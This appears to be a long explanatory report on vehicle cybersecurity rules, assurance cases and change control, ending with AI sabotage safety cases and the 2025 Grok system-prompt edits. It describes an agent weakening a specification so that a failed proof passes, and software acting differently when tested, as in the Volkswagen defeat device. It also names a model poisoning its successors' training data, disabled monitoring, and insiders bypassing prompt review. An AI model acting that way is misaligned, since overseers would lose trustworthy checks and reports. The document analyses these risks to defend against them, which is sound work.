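Human review matters most for the specification, because a proof assistant cannot check whether the specification is the right one. An agent that could edit it might make a failed proof succeed by weakening the requirement, such as by removing the speed limit from the earlier function. Developers therefore need to protect the specification from unauthorised changes as carefully as the code, and a person other than the proof's author should approve any change to it.

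## United Nations rules on vehicle cybersecurity and software updates

For years no law required carmakers to sign firmware or protect their update systems. That began to change in January 2021, when United Nations Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, and Regulation 156, on software updates, came into force. Both work through type approval, in which a government authority examines a vehicle model before the maker may sell it.

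### Countries and dates

GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, listed 61 parties to Regulation 156 in April 2026. They include the European Union and its member states, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The United States, Canada and China are not on the list. China does have its own mandatory standards on vehicle cybersecurity and software updates, which began to apply to new models in January 2026.

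A country on the list does not have to ban cars that lack approval. The European Commission (2025) explains in a proposal on UN vehicle rules that each party can write a regulation into its own law once the regulation is in force. Great Britain did so only in November 2025, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025). The main dates below come from the agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* and the British government's *International Vehicle Standards* (2025).

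| Vehicles | Regulation 155 | Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, new models | July 2022 | July 2022 if the maker's later updates affect approved features, otherwise July 2024 |
| EU, new cars of existing models | July 2024 | July 2026 if the maker's later updates affect approved features |
| Great Britain, new models | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Great Britain, new cars of existing models | June 2027 | June 2027 |

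Special-purpose vehicles and those that several companies build in stages have later dates, some as late as July 2029.

### Regulation 155

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), in the Official Journal of the European Union, applies to cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one electronic control unit. A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find and treat risks, test its vehicles and respond to attacks. These processes must cover a model from its development until the last vehicle is no longer in use. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority must withdraw it if the manufacturer stops meeting the requirements.

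The maker then applies for approval of each model and must assess the model's risks against a list of threats in an annex. Much of that list reads like a summary of the Impala and Jeep research. The list includes needlessly open internet ports, malicious messages on the CAN bus, devices plugged into the diagnostic port and forged updates. It also covers stolen signing keys, software altered before the update process began, staff who abuse their access to the maker's servers, and false values for parameters such as the threshold for firing an airbag. For each relevant risk, the maker must apply the protection given in the annex or another adequate one.

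The authority checks the maker's documents and then tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the documented protections. It tests only a sample of the protections, concentrating on the risks that the maker rated high, and may run the tests with the maker. It must refuse approval if the maker overlooked a listed threat, failed to treat a risk it had identified, or did too little testing.

Approved models must also be able to detect attacks and provide data for investigating them, neither of which the Jeep could do. The maker has to monitor cars already on the road, report to the authority at least once a year, and deal with serious vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define. GM's repair of the Impala would surely have been too slow, but a maker and an authority could disagree about whether six months is reasonable.

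Only vehicle makers can obtain approval, so they have to pass security requirements on to their suppliers, usually by contract. The risk assessment must consider how parts interact as well as each part alone. The Impala research suggests that assessing interactions is one of the regulation's more valuable requirements.

### Regulation 156

The original text of *UN Regulation No. 156* counts a change to configuration parameters as a software update, so the rules apply even if a maker changes a single number and leaves the program alone. The maker also needs a second management system, for updates, with its own three-year certificate.

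The regulation identifies approved software by an RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), where X is the number of another UN regulation. A car's steering software, for example, has one identifier for its approval under Regulation 79, even if the software is spread over several control units. For each identifier, the maker keeps a register of every relevant software version before and after an update, with data for checking that the files are unchanged. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port and look it up.

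The maker has to protect the identifier against unauthorised changes, but a control unit with altered firmware might still report the approved number. Detecting the alteration would require checking the software itself. The regulation also lets the register hold simple checksums instead of hashes, and an attacker can alter a file so that its checksum stays the same. A separate clause requires makers to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates but does not specify a method, and Uptane is one way to comply.

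Before an update, the maker must identify which cars should receive it and check whether it is compatible with their last known hardware and software. The maker must record whether the update affects any approved system or adds a function that was absent when the authority approved the model. It must also test the update, protect it from manipulation and be able to tell the owner what will change.

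An over-the-air update may start only if the car has enough power to finish it and to recover if it fails. The car must prevent driving during the installation if that could be unsafe. An update that needs a skilled person, for instance to recalibrate a sensor, can proceed only if that person is present or in control of the process.

After an update, the car must be able to show its user whether it worked. If the update failed or was interrupted, the car has to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. Uptane's spare copy of the last working version serves the same purpose.

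### Amendments up to 2026

Regulation 155 has changed little. GlobalAutoRegs lists three supplements, which clarified the transitional rules, improved the examples of false messages, and extended the scope to all motorcycles and other light vehicles. The last took effect in January 2025.

Regulation 156 changed more, with a new series of amendments making the originally optional RXSWIN mandatory. No country objected within six months, so the amendments became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU N° 156* (2026). On the interpretation given in a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, they require an identifier for every approval that the maker assesses during an update, unless the maker plans no updates for that system.

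Governments have not agreed on who should issue the certificates. A maker can currently get its management certificate from one country's authority and its vehicle approval from another's. In March 2026 Germany reported a case where this had made assessment and enforcement difficult, and it proposed that a single authority issue both. GlobalAutoRegs records that carmakers' and suppliers' associations oppose the idea, because a maker that uses several authorities would need several approvals of the same management system. A meeting in September 2026 ended without consensus.

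Germany's concern seems justified, because an authority that never saw the management system has to trust another country's judgement of it, and manufacturers could seek out the least demanding authority. Regulation 155 partly guards against this by requiring authorities to share their methods and criteria with each other before they grant their first approval.

### The engineering standards

The regulations set the outcomes a maker must achieve, and two international standards describe how engineers can achieve them. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cybersecurity engineering over a vehicle's life, including how to analyse threats and divide responsibilities between makers and suppliers. It also requires a "cybersecurity case", a structured argument that the product is secure enough. ISO 24089, published in 2023, covers software updates, including the company's organisation, the update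 package and the campaign that delivers it.

The UN rules do not require makers to follow ISO/SAE 21434 or ISO 24089. The Vehicle Certification Agency says that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, and calls ISO 24089 the closest standard to Regulation 156. The UN's guidance on Regulation 156 also refers to ISO 24089, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that this guidance is not mandatory. A maker that follows the standards still has to convince the authority that each model meets the regulations.

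### A threat analysis for one update

Suppose a carmaker wants to raise the top speed for automatic lane keeping in its cars from 110 to 130 km/h by changing one number in the steering software. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the engineers would first identify what needs protection, which here is the integrity of that number.

The engineers then ask what could happen if someone changed the limit without authorization. If it were set to 200 km/h, the car might steer itself while going too fast for its cameras to see far enough ahead, and leave the road. People could die, so the engineers rate the impact as severe, the highest of four levels.

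Next they list the ways an attacker could cause this and rate how feasible each one is. A table converts impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. Suppose that in this maker's table a severe impact scores 5 if the attack's feasibility is high, 4 if medium, 3 if low and 2 if very low. The analysis might look like this:

| Threat | Risk at first | Protection | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
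| A forged over-the-air update | 5 | The steering unit checks a digital signature | 2 |
| A thief uses the maker's signing key | 4 | Offline keys, with several signatures required | 2 |
| An employee alters the number before signing | 4 | A second engineer compares the final file with the approved value | 3 |
| An attacker reinstalls an older version with a known flaw | 5 | The unit refuses lower release numbers | 2 |
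| A device on the diagnostic port alters the number | 5 | Strong authentication for changes to parameters | 3 |

The maker has to decide whether to accept the remaining risks, reduce them further, share them (for example through insurance) or avoid them by dropping the feature. The scores alone are a poor guide to this decision. The dishonest employee and the diagnostic device both score 3, but the device affects one car while the employee could reach the whole fleet, so the maker should deal with the risk from the employee first.

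It could also limit the harm from every threat at once. A separate control unit could prevent the car from steering itself above 130 km/h, whatever limit the steering software contains. An attacker would then have to compromise both units. The maker should give the second unit its own keys, or the thief in the table could rewrite both.

Under Regulation 156, if the authority approved the steering system only up to 110 km/h, the maker needs an extension of the approval and a new RXSWIN before it sends the update. The threat analysis does not show that 130 km/h is safe, so the maker also needs a safety analysis and road tests.

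### Models withdrawn from sale

The clearest effect of the rules so far is that carmakers stopped selling some older models in Europe. Kaufmann (2024), in *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models*, lists Volkswagen's Up and Transporter T6.1 and Porsche's Macan, Boxster and Cayman, and says Audi, Renault and Smart also planned withdrawals. Volkswagen's brand chief, Thomas Schäfer, said the Up would have needed a completely new electronic architecture, "which would simply be too expensive".

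S&P Global Mobility, a market research company, was more cautious in July 2024, confirming five of the nine models that the press had reported as discontinued because of the rules: the three Porsches and Audi's R8 and TT. It estimated that adapting an existing model can easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features. That is a small sum for a car that sells in large numbers, which suggests that the rules mostly hastened the end of models that were already close to being discontinued. Volkswagen said as much about the T6.1, whose successors were already on sale.

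BusinessLive's *Cybersecurity laws kill some petrol Porsche models in EU* (2024) reports that Porsche expected to keep selling the withdrawn cars, the petrol Macan and 718 (the Boxster and Cayman), in South Africa and other markets for about two years. South Africa is a party to Regulation 156. Two high-performance versions stayed on sale in Europe because Porsche makes so few of them.

Withdrawals show that the rules have force, but not that approved cars are harder to attack. Testing that would require attacking cars designed before and after the rules with the same skill and effort.

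### The United States

The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, none of which covers cybersecurity in general. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, published voluntary cybersecurity guidance in 2022. Its main power is to require a recall once a defect is known, as with the Jeep. Engineers are therefore free to choose their methods, but NHTSA usually learns of a weakness only after the cars are on the road.

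The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, a binding rule published in January 2025, restricts software and hardware from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. It covers the systems that connect a passenger car to the outside world, and the software of cars that can drive without constant supervision. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Makers with sufficiently close ties to either country may not sell new connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build the cars there.

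The rule has large exceptions. It excludes open-source software and firmware that directly controls hardware. It also exempts software written before 17 March 2026, provided that no Chinese or Russian company maintains or alters it after that date. The part on automated driving does not cover ordinary driver assistance, such as the lane-keeping system in the example above.

The UN rules assess how well a maker manages risk, wherever it is based, while the US rule restricts technology based on who supplied it. The US approach addresses a danger that signatures cannot remove, since a maker or supplier under pressure from its government could sign a harmful update. But it does nothing about careless engineering, or about domestic companies that deceive regulators. The published flaws in the 2014 Jeep did not depend on a Chinese or Russian supplier, so the rule would not have kept that car off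 the market.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. During a test the car limited its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, but on the road it relaxed its emissions controls and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. About 590,000 cars in the United States had illegal software of this kind, and Volkswagen said some 11 million cars were affected worldwide.

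In AI terms, the cars had one objective during tests and another on the road. Checking the software's digital signature and hash would not have revealed this, because the software came from Volkswagen and matched the approved file. Two-party authorisation would also have helped little, because several engineers and managers knew about the deception.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it while testing three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the tests and expected to find that American diesels were clean. The two Volkswagens passed in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was generally within the limit.

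The researchers published their results in 2014, and Californian and federal regulators asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and offered a recall. California tested the repaired cars and found they still emitted too much. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

In 2016 the company agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle claims over its two-litre cars. About $10 billion of that was for buying back cars and compensating their owners, and $4.7 billion was for reducing pollution and promoting cleaner vehicles. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three crimes and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. The two agreements total up to $19 billion, excluding the separate settlement for larger engines.

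Volkswagen had also used a software update to improve the deception. According to the US Justice Department, employees told regulators and customers that the update would make the cars better, although they knew it used the steering angle to recognise tests more reliably. Regulation 156 would have required Volkswagen to record the update's purpose and its effect on approved systems. Dishonest employees could have written a false record, which might still have helped prosecutors but would not have stopped the update.

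### Paperwork and process

The Volkswagen case supports the common complaint that Regulations 155 and 156 certify paperwork. The Vehicle Certification Agency describes both as "audit based", with an assessment of the management system and interviews with staff. The authority's vehicle test checks whether the documented protections are present, so it may miss a flaw that nobody documented, and a maker with weak engineering could pass if its documents are good. Words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate" also leave much to the authority's judgement.

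Regulators could instead prescribe particular protections. A rule that every gateway must check signatures on its firmware would be easy to test and would have stopped the Jeep attack at the gateway. But detailed rules become outdated. Regulators writing them in 2011 might have concentrated on CD players and telephone modems, and would have had little reason to mention the customer login servers that researchers broke into in 2026. Regulation 155 puts servers first on its list of threats and requires manufacturers to look for threats that are not on the list.

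Many of the failures in the earlier cases were also failures of process, such as GM's slow response to the Impala research. No single technical requirement would have fixed them all, but a maker that has to show every three years how it handles vulnerabilities at least needs staff assigned to that work.

So there is a good case for regulating process, but the authorities rely too much on evidence from the maker. After the emissions scandal, European regulators added road tests to emissions approvals, and they can now test cars already on sale. They could test cybersecurity the same way, by buying approved cars without telling the maker and paying specialists to attack them, much as DARPA's Red Team attacked the helicopter. This would find weak protections more reliably than it would find deliberate deception, since hidden behaviour may appear only under conditions the testers never create.

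Enforcement is also uncertain once a car model is out of production. Under Regulation 155, makers are expected to look after cars until the last one leaves the road. The threat of losing approvals gives a maker reason to comply while it still has new cars to sell, but much less reason once it has left the market. A 2026 paper to the UN's vehicle working group, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, raised the questions of what legal basis such duties have after production ends and which authority they are meant for.

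## Assurance cases that join safety and security

An authority that approves a car relies largely on the maker's own documents, so it needs a way to judge whether they show that the car is safe. Engineers in several industries set out their reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure in a stated use. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) lists military systems, offshore oil, railways and nuclear power as fields that require explicit safety cases. Carmakers also write safety cases, and ISO/SAE 21434 now requires a similar case for cybersecurity, but the two are hard to join.

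### Claims, arguments and evidence

Current practice follows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed everyday arguments in the 1950s. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "this car stops within 40 metres from 100 km/h". The evidence might be braking tests. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for instance because the test car had the same brakes, tyres and software as the cars on sale. An assumption is a claim that the writer does not support. Cobos, Ruddle and Sabaliauskaite, in *Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach*, add rebuttals, which are counterarguments that would lead to a different conclusion. Here, one rebuttal is that all the tests took place on dry roads.

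No single test can support a claim as broad as "the car is safe", so the writer of an assurance case breaks it down. *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), a code of practice from the British Standards Institution, describes the usual steps. The writer makes a vague claim precise, splits a claim about the whole system into claims about its parts, or replaces a claim about the real system with one about something easier to test, such as a prototype. Replacing a claim this way needs particular care because the argument then depends on the prototype and the product being alike.

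The traditional alternative is a fixed list of tests that every product must pass. Cobos and colleagues consider this simple and transparent, but warn that makers may concentrate on passing the tests, citing the diesel emissions scandal as an example. An assurance case is harder to assess because it can run to thousands of pages and someone has to judge whether its argument is sound.

### How attackers undermine a safety case

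Safety engineers plan mainly for accidents and worn parts, and they often rely on failures being independent. Suppose a car's brakes fail once in 100,000 hours of driving, and its engine controller accelerates the car unprompted equally rarely. If the two failures are independent, they coincide in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours:

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000.

In a fleet of a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, both failures would coincide by chance about once every 25 years, so an engineer might reasonably leave the combination out of the safety case. But an attacker who can reach both control units can cause both failures at once in every car within reach, so that estimate no longer applies. BSI uses the same combination to show how attackers make simultaneous failures credible.

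Backup systems lose some of their value for the same reason. A second control unit protects well against a broken part, but if both units run the same software, one flaw exposes both, and the extra unit may give an attacker another way in.

The evidence can also go out of date. Test results apply only to the software that engineers tested, and an over-the-air update can replace that software overnight. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud observe that it can be tricky to show that a delivered device is equivalent to the one evaluators examined, even when the changes to its software seem small. If the maker records the software's hash with each test result, an assessor can check whether the result still applies.

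An attacker may even target the evidence. A compromised testing tool could insert malicious code or suppress a fault it finds. A car can also become less secure without being modified, because attack tools improve, so a security argument that was sound at launch may be wrong five years later.

### Security-informed safety and PAS 11281

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud call their approach security-informed safety. They start with an existing safety case and ask how an attacker would affect each part of it. Their example is an outline case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. Its top claim is that the device delivers its service acceptably, which they split into a claim about the present and a claim about the future. The claim about the present depends on users having the right training, on the device's settings, on the supplier delivering the product that the evaluators examined,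 and on the quality of that product.

Some of these claims keep their wording but need more evidence. To show that the settings are right, for example, the maker now has to control who can change them and have someone else check the result. Other claims become broader. The claim about the future originally covered events such as component failures, and it now also covers malicious events, which someone must detect and deal with. The researchers also add claims that the device protects confidential information, since stolen design details can help an attacker, and that it does not help anyone attack it or other systems.

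By the end, a significant part of the outline dealt explicitly with security. This suggests that a maker can't just add a security chapter to a finished safety case. But the outline was only an illustration, and the researchers had yet to complete a case for a realistic system.

Bloomfield and Stroud later helped write PAS 11281, a 2018 BSI code of practice sponsored by a UK government security body. Although PAS stands for "publicly available specification", the document gives recommendations and says it should not be treated as a specification. It recommends an assurance case for every safety-relevant product, covering attacks at every stage from design to disposal. It also recommends that makers obtain supporting material from their suppliers and include it in the case.

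Several of its other recommendations would have helped in the Impala and Jeep cases. Safety should not depend on any single component, nobody should install an update without verifying where it came from, and a car should record each change to a safety-relevant parameter, with its time and origin. A maker may leave out a disproportionate measure but should record why.

Stroud argues in *PAS 11281* that the code complements ISO/SAE 21434, which provides a general framework for managing risk but no specific protections. He also quotes a proposed guide to UN Regulation 155 that says manufacturers may use PAS 11281, and other standards on claims, arguments and evidence, to justify their design decisions. BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026) replaces the 2018 edition and aligns the code with newer British standards for self-driving vehicles. BSI now describes a rough division of labour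 in which security staff identify threats and weaknesses and safety staff assess the consequences and manage the risk.

### The TIGARS golf cart

TIGARS, a British-Japanese research project, tried parts of this approach on a Yamaha golf cart converted into a self-driving taxi for private land. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020) describes how the team examined the connections between the cart's components and considered what would happen if data were missing or wrong, listing both malicious and accidental causes. The team assumed a skilled attacker with expert knowledge of the cart, because anyone can buy a production vehicle and study it.

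If the camera sends no image, for example, the hardware may have failed or someone may have tampered with the lens. Either could make the cart stop unnecessarily, so the team recommended automatic checks on the camera and the quality of its images. The team also found that an attacker who altered the cart's target speed could crash it into obstacles that its laser sensor had already detected. An attacker might also trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction. Stopping could therefore be the attacker's goal, although safety engineers often treat it as the safe response to a fault.

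The project also had trouble producing reliable test results. In a small indoor laboratory, the vision software often identified a printed picture of a car as a bed. In the simulator, timing varied from one run to the next, so if engineers changed the software and repeated a test, they could not assume that the change had caused any difference in the result. This is a serious problem for a manufacturer that has to retest a vehicle after every security update.

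Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues recommend that an assurance case for an autonomous vehicle explain at least what the system is and where it will operate, how much trust it needs, whether it is trustworthy enough to deploy, and whether it will remain so as threats change. They expected PAS 11281 to be "challenging for industry". The cart is weak evidence that it would be, because it was a research vehicle whose developers had only begun to consider security.

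### CASCADE

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology worked with the vehicle industry to develop CASCADE, a method for writing security assurance cases. They began by asking what companies needed. *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (Mohamad, Åström et al., 2020), co-written with staff of Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo, reports the results.

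*Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) identifies 13 ways a vehicle maker could use a security assurance case, and 13 regulations, standards and other documents that require or suggest one. Its review of the research literature found many methods for writing cases, but none that adequately met the companies' needs. The review also found little on how to check the quality of a finished case.

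CASCADE starts with assets, the things in a vehicle that are worth protecting, instead of a list of known attacks. The researchers illustrated it with a headlamp system from ISO/SAE 21434, where an asset might be the signal that switches the lamp on. According to Mohamad's earlier thesis, *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems*, the method divides a case into layers and blocks so that different people can write them at different stages of development. Engineers can reuse parts of a case for smaller components. The method also includes checks on the quality of the case.

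Security experts at one large vehicle maker evaluated CASCADE and concluded that it suited the company's way of working and could handle the company's size and complex products. Researchers later tried it at a large maker of medical devices. They found 17 uses for a security case there, but the company would have needed a new staff role, guidelines for design reviews and extra criteria for deciding when a piece of work was finished.

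These evaluations show that engineers could use the method, but showing that it makes products harder to attack would require comparing products developed with and without it. Vehicle makers had helped define what CASCADE should do, so it is unsurprising that it suited a vehicle maker. The medical study is a better test of whether it works in other industries.

### A worked case for a speed limit

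Suppose the authority approves a town's driverless shuttle buses for speeds up to 40 km/h. One computer, the planner, chooses the speed. A separate limiter cuts power to the motor if the shuttle goes faster than the limit stored in the limiter's memory.

The top claim is that the shuttle keeps its approved speed limit. The maker first has to define this. Since sensors are imperfect and computers take time to react, it might mean that the shuttle's true speed never exceeds 45 km/h.

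The maker also has to say which attackers the case covers. PAS 11281 includes a five-level scale of attackers. Level 4 is a capable group, such as organised criminals, that can spend several working weeks breaking into a system and can influence insiders. Level 5 is a hostile state or something similar. This case covers attackers up to level 4, and the maker plans separately how to recover from an attack by a state.

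An ordinary safety case would claim that the limiter keeps the shuttle within whatever speed limit it stores. Track tests or a formal proof of the limiter's code could support this claim. The main doubt is whether the limiter receives the correct speed, since any unit on a CAN bus may be able to send a false reading. The limiter should therefore measure wheel speed itself and compare it with another source.

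The limiter could work perfectly, however, and still let the shuttle do 80 km/h if an attacker had changed the stored number to 80. A joint case therefore needs three more claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change the limit without authority | Tests in which the limiter rejects unsigned and outdated files, records of who holds the signing keys, and a report from specialists hired to attack it | A supplier's leftover test function can write to the limiter's memory without a signature |
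| A second computer would detect a change | Timed trials in which engineers alter the number, and a protected log of changes | One stolen key lets an attacker rewrite both computers |
| The shuttle would then stop safely | Trials on every type of road along the route, and a hazard analysis that includes attackers | The attacker wants the shuttle to stop, and sets off a false alarm at a junction |

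The leftover test function is a realistic worry, since GM's engineers did not expect the test mode that disabled the Impala's brakes. BSI suggests auditing suppliers or requiring them by contract to disclose such functions, but both methods could miss one. The maker could instead store the limit in memory that nobody can rewrite without opening the unit and moving a physical switch. The maker would then have to send a technician to every shuttle whenever the authority approved a new limit, but new limits should be rare.

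The claim about detection has to include a time. Suppose the shuttle's speed can rise by 3.6 km/h each second. If the second computer checks the stored number once a second and takes another 0.3 seconds to cut the power, a shuttle already travelling at 40 km/h could reach

40 + 3.6 × 1.3 ≈ 44.7 km/h.

This is just under the 45 km/h limit in the top claim. With a check every two seconds, the shuttle could reach about 48.3 km/h, which would make the top claim false even though the second computer had detected the change and cut the power as designed.

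The two computers need separate keys, kept by different people, and the hired specialists should try to alter both with a single set of stolen credentials.

The claim about stopping is the hardest to support. If only the stored limit has changed, it is probably safer for the shuttle to slow to 15 km/h, continue to the next bus stop and wait there than to brake at once. But if the attacker also controls the planner, driving any further is risky, so the shuttle should brake immediately. The maker has to decide in advance which signs of tampering call for which response.

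False alarms complicate that decision. The TIGARS cart stopped completely after a single mistaken braking signal, and the team proposed having it react only after several signals in a row. This would prevent some unnecessary stops but delay the necessary ones. At 40 km/h the shuttle travels about 11 metres a second, so waiting half a second would add five to six metres to its stopping distance. The maker also has to consider the whole fleet, because an attacker who could stop every shuttle at once might block the town's ambulances.

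### Security patches and other conflicts

Suppose a researcher then reports a flaw in the limiter's signature check. The supplier can deliver a patch in two days, but a full round of safety tests takes four weeks. An attacker may be able to change the speed limit until the patch is installed, but installing it before the tests are finished would mean running the shuttles on software that nobody has fully tested.

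The maker can use the case to decide which tests to repeat first. The patch changes how the limiter checks signatures, so engineers have to repeat the tests for unauthorised changes. They should also repeat the timed trials if the patched software could slow down detection or the power cut, because an extra delay of a tenth of a second would raise the highest speed to just over 45 km/h. The trials of stopping on different roads remain valid if the braking software still has the same hash and the limiter cannot interfere with it. A maker therefore has less to retest if it keeps its programs separate, for instance with a verified kernel such as seL4.

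Meanwhile the maker could close the shuttles' remote connections, as Fiat Chrysler did for the Jeep, or take the shuttles off the road. BSI recommends having enough staff to review safety cases so that patches are not delayed unnecessarily. If the organisation does delay an update, a designated person should approve the decision, and the organisation should record its reasons and assess the risk.

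Repeating all the assurance work after a patch will often be impossible. The TIGARS notes quote an estimate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. No maker can do that after every patch, so the maker has to show convincingly in the assurance case which parts of the vehicle the patch did not affect.

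Other conflicts have no such technical solution. BSI gives the example of a door that stays locked when its control system fails, which keeps intruders out but could trap people in a fire. Another example is a car that calls the emergency services after a crash. If it calls too readily, attackers could use many cars to flood the emergency lines, but if the services block suspicious callers, they may miss a real crash. BSI says that security must not dilute safety responsibilities, but admits that this doesn't settle whose safety comes first.

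British government guidance, *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors*, advises teams to deal with these conflicts from the start of a project, because late compromises can introduce new risks. But *Cyber security advisory* says that growing interest in joint assurance has not yet produced useful tools and practice in UK defence. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) offers a framework for joint cases because there was little guidance on how to structure them.

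### Criticisms of assurance cases

Cobos and colleagues summarise criticisms of safety cases that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson made in 2011. She warned of box-ticking, too little attention to uncertainty and unsafe behaviour, and confirmation bias. For example, an engineer whose job is to argue that a shuttle is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that a good one includes rebuttals and undergoes independent review. BSI recommends such a review, with more scrutiny for more critical systems, but it accepts reviewers from the same company if they did not work on the product. These reviewers may be reluctant to delay a colleague's launch. Outside specialists with permission to attack the product, like DARPA's Red Team, are a stronger safeguard.

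Assurance cases also go out of date. BSI recommends reviewing them every year, and more often if threats change quickly. A yearly review may come too late for a vehicle that receives new software every month. It would be better to review the relevant part of the case whenever a file's hash changes or someone reports a new flaw.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud were building software to collect evidence during development and add it to the case automatically. This could keep the documents current, but a person still has to decide whether the argument holds. The organisation also has to know where its evidence is. Mohamad found that companies mostly left security evidence to individual teams, without an overall system, and that their difficulties were more organisational than technical.

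The most fundamental criticism is that nobody can give a credible probability for an attack. Engineers can count how often a type of brake valve fails, but past attacks are a poor guide to what a new group with new tools will do. BSI largely concedes this. Some analysts use an attack's difficulty as a substitute for its likelihood, but likelihood also depends on whether anyone has a motive to attack and how determined they are.

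A better reply is to drop the probability and claim that the shuttle withstands attackers up to level 4. The authority can test this by giving skilled people several weeks to break in. If they fail, that is evidence for the claim, but not proof. The authority still won't know how often such attackers will try, which it would need to know to weigh spending on more security against spending on, say, better brakes.

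### AI developers' safety cases

Some AI developers have begun to publish similar arguments about language models. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report concluding that the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. Its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 considered whether that model might poison the training data of its successors.

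Anthropic dealt with human intruders separately, in a 2025 account of how it protects its models' weights, mainly from theft. But the safety and security arguments depend on each other. Tests of a model's behaviour apply only to the weights tested, and relying on monitoring assumes that nobody has disabled the monitoring software. If someone alters the weights or that software, a conclusion about sabotage may no longer hold. Without the security evidence, a language model's safety case therefore has the same gap as a vehicle safety case that ignores attackers.

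The claims about the shuttle's speed limit also apply fairly well to a language model. A developer would argue that nobody can change the weights, system prompt or filters without authority, that it would detect a change, and that it could then restore the approved version without harming people who depend on the service. The top claim is much harder to make precise, because no single number in a language model shows which requests it will refuse, whereas an inspector can read the number 40 in the shuttle's memory.

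The evidence can also go out of date sooner, because an operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, whereas a carmaker might update its software every few weeks. The developer's safety tests with the old prompt may be a poor guide to how the model behaves with the new one. The developer therefore needs to control who can edit the prompt and decide which edits require new tests before they take effect.

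## Changes to the standing instructions of Grok and of coding agents

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, misbehaved in public three times in 2025 after changes to its instructions. Employees made the first two changes without approval. In the third case, a software update restored instructions that xAI had retired. The incidents are so well documented partly because Grok replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can read its replies.

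### An employee's edit in February

xAI let people read Grok's system prompt by asking the chatbot for it, and in February 2025 users of X found a new instruction there to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. For a short time, Grok left such sources out of its answers. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out.

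Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. He thought the system had worked as it should, because the prompt was open and people could see the edit.

Users could detect the change by reading the exact words of Grok's instructions, so they did not have to guess from its answers what had changed. But one employee could apparently change what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval. A rule requiring a second person's approval would have stopped the edit, regardless of where the employee had worked before.

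### The edit of 14 May

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that when users asked about the names of a streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match, Grok's replies mentioned claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. CNBC reporters who tested the bot got similar replies. According to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, users of X reported the problem, and Grok appeared to work normally the next day.

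xAI also published an explanation that day, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces. The company said that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of its policies. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but someone had circumvented it. The company did not explain how, name the person or release the text of the edit.

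Grok gave users a version of the instruction, but language models often make things up, so its account is weak evidence of what the instruction said. Grok later questioned the accepted figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI blamed the same edit. Outsiders could not check that explanation either without the text of the edit.

The May incident is more worrying than the February one because a review rule was in place and failed to prevent it. A rule that staff can bypass only constrains people who intend to follow it. To stop a determined insider, the deployment system has to reject any prompt that a second person hasn't approved, just as a control unit rejects unsigned firmware.

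### Retired instructions return in July

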